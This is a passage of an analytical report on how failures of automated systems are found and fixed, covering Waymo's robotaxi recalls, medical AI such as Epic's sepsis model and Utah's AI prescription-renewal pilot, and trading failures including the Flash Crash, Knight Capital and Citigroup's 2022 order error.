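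A company that never recalled anything would be more worrying than Waymo, whose monitoring found the first school-bus violation without a complaint or a citation. Waymo's injury rate on city streets is also low. The company told NHTSA that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians, so a violation did not mean the car would have hit a child who stepped out.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. As Koopman says, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." The two freeway recalls list 24 entries into closed lanes, none of which led to a collision. Even if those entries were independent, the true chance of a collision per entry could be as high as about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But seven happened on one day in one area, so they weren't independent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

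Whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses is disputed. The company says its cars were already better, and its safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall. Koopman mentions a rough calculation that puts Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse. The comparison depends on how many stopped buses each group encounters, which is hard to measure, and on how many violations are recorded. Austin's buses carry cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. Human drivers also commit this violation, and on 12 January five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo.

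Koopman also argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. This is unfair as a comparison of rates, because no individual drives as far as a fleet, but it is reasonable to compare how well each corrects its behaviour. According to Koopman, only about 2 percent of the drivers caught by Austin's cameras are caught again. Every Waymo with the same software has the same fault, so until the company finds a repair that works, it can expect more violations wherever conditions trigger that fault.

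Koopman criticizes Waymo's handling of repairs more strongly. He writes that for school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo made a quick fix, kept driving, had more incidents and filed a recall only after prominent news stories. He accepts that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls, but he asks why the quick fixes weren't recalls from the start and why anyone should trust the next one. He wrote this in June 2026, before that month's closed-lane repair also failed.

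### Repairs that remove the situation

As of late November 2026, Waymo had not finished a remedy for closed freeway lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. This protects road workers immediately and is probably the right decision. But it doesn't improve how the software handles a closed lane, so a year without freeway incidents under this restriction wouldn't be evidence that the problem had been fixed.

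Waymo took a similar approach to floods earlier in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where and when its cars could drive and updated their maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. Neither measure changes what a car does once it detects deep water, so a car that meets a flood missing from both the forecast and the map might still not stop.

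Restrictions of this kind work best when the company can list the places to avoid, as it can with freeways. Construction zones and floods appear overnight, and a police officer may step into any intersection, so the company has to know about each one in advance to avoid it. For this reason, Koopman thinks temporary restrictions are hard to get right. Waymo's closed-lane measures support his view. In April the company improved its cars' awareness of closures, and in November it tried to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Soon after each change, more cars drove into closed lanes.

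A pause can still be useful if the company uses it to work on the problem. Waymo has the sensor records of at least 24 entries into closed lanes. It can replay them with new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, and stage new closures on a test track. Its cars also still encounter cones and closed lanes on city streets, where a mistake at 25 mph is easier to survive. None of this fully reproduces a freeway at night, with fast traffic behind the car and a gap between the cones.

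The cars will eventually have to return to freeways, ideally with safety drivers at first, to test whether the repair works. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures in a row without wrongly entering one to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. The count would have to restart if an update changed how the software predicts or ranks hazards, because a change to prediction set off the school-bus violations.

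## Medical AI: recall records, adverse-event reports and clinical studies

Mistakes by medical software are much easier to miss than Waymo's violations, many of which people saw as they happened because school buses carry cameras and police guard freeway closures. When a patient falls ill a year after a clear scan, her doctors may never look at that scan again. Regulators and researchers have plenty of evidence that AI devices go wrong, but they can seldom tell whether the AI was the cause.

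### How devices reach the market and change afterwards

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's *510(k)* process, in which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. If nothing similar exists, a device of low or moderate risk can go through the *De Novo* process, in which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

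The 510(k) process does not require makers to try a device on patients before selling it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass down a chain of devices, each cleared because it resembles an older one. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that the older device may not even contain AI, in an investigation that Tuoi Tre News also published as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Resemblance to an older product is weaker evidence for software that has learned from examples than for a steel needle, because two programs with the same score on one hospital's scans can perform very differently on another's.

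Makers often want to improve such software after it goes on sale. To avoid filing again for each change, they need a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact. For example, a company whose software finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it on images from new scanner models, and to release each version only if it misses no more nodules than the last. The company could not use that plan to make the software detect broken ribs as well.

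Waymo's school-bus violations began after an update to its prediction software. A rule of this kind would have required the company to specify its tests in advance, but it would have prevented the violations only if one of those tests had included a stopped school bus.

### Recalls

The best-known study of recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025). In November 2024 they looked up 950 FDA-cleared AI devices in the agency's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. The makers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

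Makers began 43 percent of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process may overlook faults that show up soon after release. Still, about 97 percent of the AI devices went a year without a recall.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Testing on patients, or at least on patients' past data, may prevent recalls, but the analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. Wider use might also affect recalls. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and one possible reason is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can find faults.

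A later paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. Makers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Most of that gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely.

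The type of product mattered more. Makers recalled 12 percent of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2 percent of software-only devices. Some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with AI, since a scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable. The low figure for software is also weak evidence of safety, because a wrong probability on a screen looks like a right one and is harder to notice than a scanner that has stopped working. Makers can also fix software faults in ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues could count only if the maker had labelled them as recalls.

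The most common type of problem reported with the recalled devices was usage, meaning that people had not used the product as its maker expected. The crash investigations in Tempe and San Francisco suggested something similar.

### Reports that neither blame nor clear the algorithm

Medical device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 such reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned just two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone. Babic and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the products are bad. Nobody publishes how often people use each device,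 and a maker with many reports may simply be diligent about reporting.

The reports are poor evidence about causes. Every one lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and the text of both indicates that the death was unrelated to the device. In another case, a patient developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment after a heart analysis had come back negative. The company filed this as an injury, then traced the false negative to a human analyst's mistake, not the software.

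A Reuters count gives some idea of how many reports leave the algorithm's role unclear, which Babic and colleagues don't estimate. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 (about 8 percent) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The true share of failures due to AI could be higher, because a surgeon may not realise that an algorithm misled her, or lower, because a software problem may be an ordinary bug.

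The most serious case in the Reuters investigation shows how little can be concluded from adverse-event reports. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so on the market. Its maker added AI in 2021, and the agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people had been injured by November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

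The increase is large enough to deserve an investigation, but it can't show that AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, and a lawsuit can prompt people to report cases they otherwise wouldn't have. An investigator would need the device's recordings from each operation, much as the NTSB had the data from Uber's car. In practice, the maker's own review is often the final account. Medtronic's implanted heart monitors use AI to discard false alarms, and at least 16 reports claimed that they had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) quotes one in which the algorithm judged an episode of irregular heartbeat to be false. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what had happened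 in each.

Better forms would solve only part of the problem, because some failures show up only across many cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease. If she turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, and a doctor who sees them one at a time would have no single error to report.

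Even a hospital that counts the cancers its program misses may not notice that the program is less accurate there than in its maker's tests. Suppose a program finds 90 percent of cancers in those tests but only 80 percent at a new hospital, which sees 50 cancers a year. The hospital expects 5 misses a year and gets about 10. If the program still found 90 percent, chance alone would produce 10 or more misses in about one year in 40, so 10 is the fewest that would count as a statistically significant change. But in about 44 percent of years the hospital would have fewer than 10 misses and find nothing unusual. This assumes that someone eventually learns of every missed cancer and traces it back to the scan.

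In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases and found that most do not mark which devices contain AI. Reuters' sources said that the US FDA unit whose scientists checked whether devices became less accurate over time lost about 15 of its 40 AI specialists in early 2025.

### The sepsis model

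The clearest case of lost accuracy involved Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, and it came to light because researchers counted every patient. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool's first version, which scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

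Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model detected only 843 of those cases (33 percent). But it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients, and only 12 percent of those alerts were correct. Alerts for a random 18 percent of patients would have detected 18 percent of the sepsis cases, and about 7 percent of them would have been correct, so the model was a little under twice as good as chance. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

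Researchers often measure such a model by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition.

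People often cite Epic's sepsis model as an example of software that fails in a new place, but it also had the wrong training objective. Hospitals wanted a warning of sepsis that their staff had not yet noticed, while Epic had trained the model to predict when staff would notice it. The two goals agree in most of the training data, because doctors recognise a lot of sepsis. They differ when staff miss it, which is when a hospital needs the warning. More data from more hospitals would not have fixed this if it was labelled the same way.

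In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different kind of model and can be tuned on each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients at four health systems, covering about 227,000 hospital visits. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the old one at all four.

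The improvement varies by hospital, even after tuning. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Between 13 and 26 percent of the patients flagged at these settings had sepsis. The test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would reduce the share caught there from 60 to 42 percent.

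The number of false alarms depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the second version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 when counted by stay. Counted by prediction, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. What nurses experience is closer to the count by prediction, unless the hospital silences repeat alerts.

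The first version of Epic's sepsis model was not an FDA-cleared device, so the recall studies do not include its failure, and no regulator ordered a repair. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it. Waymo's school-bus repair was imperfect, but every affected car received it, whereas each hospital had to learn of the sepsis model's problem and decide for itself whether to switch.

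A model's accuracy can also decline at a hospital where it was once good. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a prediction model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. Its false positives increased over time, and a smaller share of its warnings proved correct. Patients, treatments and record-keeping all change, so a model can get worse even if nobody changes it.

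### Doctors as a safeguard

Where AI only advises, its makers and regulators count on a clinician to catch its mistakes. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch some of them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an experiment in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses with AI assistance. Systematically biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce this effect.

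Reliance on AI may also weaken the skill that doctors need when it is absent. The main evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors measure their success by how often they find at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer. That rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

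All 19 doctors were experienced, so the decline was not due to trainees who had never learned to work unaided. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the patients who had unassisted examinations may have been different after the AI arrived. The two periods also lasted only three months each. The confidence interval for the decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if the AI caused it, the effect could be small. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

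If the effect is real, it weakens oversight in a way that a hospital would struggle to detect, because the doctor's results look as good or better while the AI works. The loss of skill shows only when the software is switched off or makes a mistake, which is when the hospital depends on the doctor. Unlike Uber's safety driver in Tempe, who was not watching the road, a doctor who had lost skill could watch closely and still miss a growth.

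Sebin and Karaman Sebin also report on a language model that advised staff in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged its recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits, or 7.8 percent. The harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes for 67 of those visits, so clinicians had kept out fewer than half. In 118 visits, the advice fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and researchers attributed no serious harm to the AI.

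This study gives the fairest available picture of AI advice in ordinary practice. The model made dangerous mistakes and staff failed to stop many of them, yet patients did about as well as before. The study had to measure both mistakes and patient outcomes to detect the mistakes without exaggerating the harm from them. However, fourteen days is too short to reveal a missed cancer or badly managed diabetes.

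### Systems that decide or act

A few medical systems act without waiting for a clinician. They differ in which decisions they are allowed to make and, just as importantly, in how soon a mistake would be noticed.

| System | What the software decides | Who could catch a mistake | How soon it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Which patients to flag | Staff who examine the patient, though they get no signal about a missed case | Hours or days |
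| Retinopathy diagnosis | Whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist | The specialist, if there is a referral; otherwise the next screening | Months or years |
| Automated insulin delivery | How much insulin to give, every few minutes | The patient, from alarms or symptoms | Minutes or hours |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Whether to renew a drug | A physician during the first phase, later mainly the patient's own doctor | Weeks or months, if ever |

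Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose it without a specialist reading the patient's eye images. The FDA based its decision on a trial led by the company's founder, which tested the system on people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The system detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the rest. It gave no result for about 4 percent of patients because their images were not good enough.

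Withholding a result when an image is poor matters as much as accuracy. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which kept driving without having identified what was ahead, IDx-DR stops and refers the patient to somebody else. But it does this only when it detects that the image is poor. It could still make a confident mistake on a clear image from a kind of patient who was rare in its training data, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear might not find out until her sight got worse.

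Automated insulin delivery has more freedom to act, since no one approves each dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts a pump to keep the level within a target range. In a six-month randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019, users of one such system increased their time in that range from 61 to 71 percent, while a comparison group stayed at 59 percent. Automated delivery works well partly because the sensor measures all day the same quantity the software is trying to control, so the software soon detects the effects of its mistakes.

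Most of its known failures have been in the parts around the algorithm. In 2024 the maker of the pump in that trial recalled a version of its phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could stop the insulin. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries, though the software that calculated the doses may have been faultless. Objective failures are also possible. An anonymous report to the FDA alleged that a hospital's insulin-dosing software lowered blood sugar twice as fast as other hospitals did and that patients were harmed, including one who died. The manufacturer could not confirm the events. If the report is right, the software was aiming for a normal reading at the expense of the patient's safety.

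Utah's trial is the closest medicine has come to a general agent. Since January 2026, an AI agent from Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It may renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians check its output for the first 250 patients (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). In return for these and other protections, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic.

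Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. At those rates, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and a physician would object to about 65 of them. Once the physicians stop checking, all 65 would go through, though some of the objections may be minor, such as wanting a blood test first.

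The evidence is also weaker than it appears. The physicians work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They judged cases after the AI had already done the work, and the experiment with 457 clinicians suggests that some would have followed a wrong recommendation. The number of patients is also small. Even if there had been no serious mistakes in the first 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 percent by the rule of three, or 120 in every 10,000 patients.

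The agent may also lack information that a patient's own doctor has. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health records a condition of the trial. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the programme had blindsided them.

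Suppose the agent renews a common blood-pressure drug for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail, and her condition slowly gets worse. Her doctor sees a patient with kidney disease who takes a drug that somebody prescribed years ago. No one has a reason to file a report, because the agent did not malfunction and the pharmacist filled a valid prescription. Robotaxi companies have sensor records of nearly every crash, but in this case nobody would know there was anything to investigate. Much of the work people give to general agents has results that are just as slow and just as easy to blame on something else. Finding such harm takes the method the Michigan researchers used for sepsis: take a large group of cases, find out what happened in each, and compare the outcomes with what the software did.

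## Trading systems: reconstructions of market failures

A bad trade usually shows up as a loss within minutes, unlike a bad prescription renewal, which may never be discovered. Exchanges also keep a time-stamped record of every order, so investigators can reconstruct a market failure almost second by second. They have done so for the Flash Crash of 2010, a runaway order system at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, and a trading error at Citigroup in 2022.

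### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes and soon recovered almost all of the loss, with no news to explain either move. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length and analyses trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. The two accounts aren't independent, because the joint report drew on an early version of the paper.

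At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the minute before, however low the price fell and however quickly the order was used up.

At first, other traders absorbed the sales. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid building up large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts out of more than 15,000. Together, these accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, about a twentieth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell, so they could not keep what they bought for long. After about nine minutes they began selling too, and the extra volume made Waddell & Reed's program sell faster,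 according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

Too few long-term buyers were left, and the fast traders mostly sold to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the joint report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

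Many individual shares kept falling. Accenture dropped from about $40 to one cent within three minutes and was back near $40 a minute later. In 20 minutes, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below where the shares had started.

### A loop between volume and selling

The program's rule was sensible on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers and a large seller can sell more without moving the price. But volume is only a measure of how easily the market can absorb a sale, and it stopped being a good one during the crash, so this was an objective failure as well as an interaction failure.

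A simplified example shows how the loop can run away. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute before somebody keeps it. If *V* is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

10,000 + *m* × 0.09 × *V*

Suppose volume is 10,000 in the minute before the program starts. *m* might be 3 on a calm day and 15 in a panic, when fast traders keep passing contracts on.

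| Minute | Contracts the program sells if *m* = 3 | Contracts the program sells if *m* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,143 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 1,209 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 1,226 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 1,231 | 8,959 |

On the calm day, sales level off at about 1,233 a minute. In the panic, they keep growing until the order is finished or something intervenes. Sales level off only if *m* × 0.09 is less than 1, which means fewer than about 11 changes of hands. The same program can therefore be harmless or dangerous, and its owner can't tell which by testing it alone, because *m* depends on everybody else's programs.

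### How much the seller mattered

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, disputed the joint report's emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. These percentages understate the order's importance, because much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly, and the program was designed to stay near 9 percent however much it sold. The order was the largest sale of the year so far by the joint report's measure, the net change in a trader's position over a day.

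Five years later, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the full record of E-mini orders, millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders did pile up in the hour before the crash, but at prices far from the current one, and such orders had little or no effect on later prices. The paper concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the joint report's explanation fits the data. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea doesn't settle what caused the crash.

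Other researchers accept that the order was large but think something made its effect worse. Kyle and Obizhaeva found that prices fell further than the order's size would predict, perhaps because the program sold so fast. Menkveld (2017) blames a breakdown in arbitrage. Traders normally buy in the market where someone is selling heavily and resell in others, which connects the seller to buyers there. When they stopped, the seller could reach only buyers in the E-mini market.

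These explanations are compatible. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the pause came, and it sold most of the rest under the same rule while prices were recovering. The order was probably the trigger, but whether it caused a crash depended on how many buyers were present and how fast the program exhausted their demand.

The fast traders' role in the crash is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause it but contributed to it by selling ahead of slower traders. They also found that the fast traders followed much the same pattern as on the three previous days. In the abstract of a later version, they kept this finding but no longer mentioned a contribution. The unchanged pattern is the more worrying result for anyone hoping to spot a dangerous program in advance, because an inspector who had watched those 16 accounts all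 week would have seen nothing unusual.

Nobody can settle these disputes by rerunning the day's trading. Uber could run its sensor data through new software because most of the relevant behaviour was in one car. In a market, every program reacts to the others, and Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers can't see the code traders used. They built a simulation in which a crash becomes more likely as fast traders outnumber long-term investors, but they describe it as only one possible explanation.

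### Knight Capital

Knight's failure had a much simpler cause. The company handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

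When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it had to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

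From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to Knight staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

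Knight's engineers then made things worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They made this reasonable guess while the system was still trading. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so it would have lost far less if it had disconnected the system before looking for the cause.

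An ordinary software fault caused Power Peg's runaway orders. The failure relevant to alignment was in oversight, because people had the evidence and authority to stop the system but did not do so in time. The software never ignored an instruction to stop, so this was not an override failure.

Knight had also had an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether other systems could send faulty orders. The SEC criticised it for making only "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Waymo's early fixes for closed freeway lanes were similarly narrow.

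### Citigroup's error

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total in a field that relied on an outside data feed, but the feed was down. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58 million. That was the number the trader expected to see, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. Other fields showed the correct total.

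A warning box then appeared with 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden and clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the remaining value, about $196 billion.

| Stage | Stopped | Still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual share orders that were too large | $248 billion | $196 billion |
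| Orders rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once trading began | $163 billion | about $25 billion |
| The trader's own cancellation after 14 minutes | The rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

The automatic controls stopped over 90 percent of the order, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader intended. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

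The most important missing control was a hard limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the bank had never installed one in London. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. On the day, this control stopped only $2.4 billion of orders.

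Human monitoring did not help stop the order. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It spent part of the 14 minutes searching the news to find out why prices were falling. A third team received only eight of its alerts because its software had filtered out the rest, and it sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake by chance while checking a junior colleague's work.

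Much of the protection came from the trading program's pacing, which wasn't primarily a safety control. The program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so most of the order hadn't reached the market by the time the trader noticed. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator responsible for the soundness of large banks, explains that such programs set their pace from the historical volume at each time of day. Waddell & Reed's program instead used the volume of the previous minute, which its own sales helped to raise. Citigroup's program could not speed itself up in this way, even though its order was about 100 times as large.

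The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but had never tested how an order passed through all of them. It had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

### Whether the safeguards work

Exchanges and regulators tightened their safeguards after the Flash Crash. At the time, a market-wide halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell by slightly less. The current threshold, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500, would have triggered a halt. Regulators also introduced price bands for individual shares. Almost by definition, these prevent the oddest trades of that day, such as sales of Accenture shares for a cent, because exchanges won't accept prices outside the bands.

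The evidence that a pause can end a crash is weaker. In CME Group's response to the joint report, its chief executive credited the five-second pause with giving buyers time to arrive, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses. The timing supports this view. In the worked example, though, a five-second pause cuts a minute's volume by only about a twelfth, which would barely slow the selling program. If the pause broke the loop, it probably did so by bringing in buyers who kept their contracts, which lowered *m*.

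Aldrich and colleagues propose a rival explanation for the recovery. As the crash began, reports of some trades reached the market late, so traders were looking at stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary.

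Later halts have had mixed results. The 7 percent halt stopped US trading four times in March 2020. Prices never reached the next threshold, but on three of the four days they closed below the level that had triggered the halt. In January 2016, China introduced a halt at 5 percent and a full closure at 7 percent. Falling prices triggered both twice in the first four trading days, and China abandoned the scheme. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the market shut, so the safeguard may have added to the selling.

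Limits on individual orders have the clearest record, because investigators can say exactly what each one stopped. But a limit works only if the firm applies it at the right point in the order process. The SEC's market access rule already required such limits when Knight failed, and Knight had several, but they checked orders before the faulty software split them up. Knight had no check that compared the software's output with its input. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. CME Group said that its credit controls, order limits and price checks all worked as designed on the day of the Flash Crash, so sound limits on each order evidently don't prevent an interaction failure.

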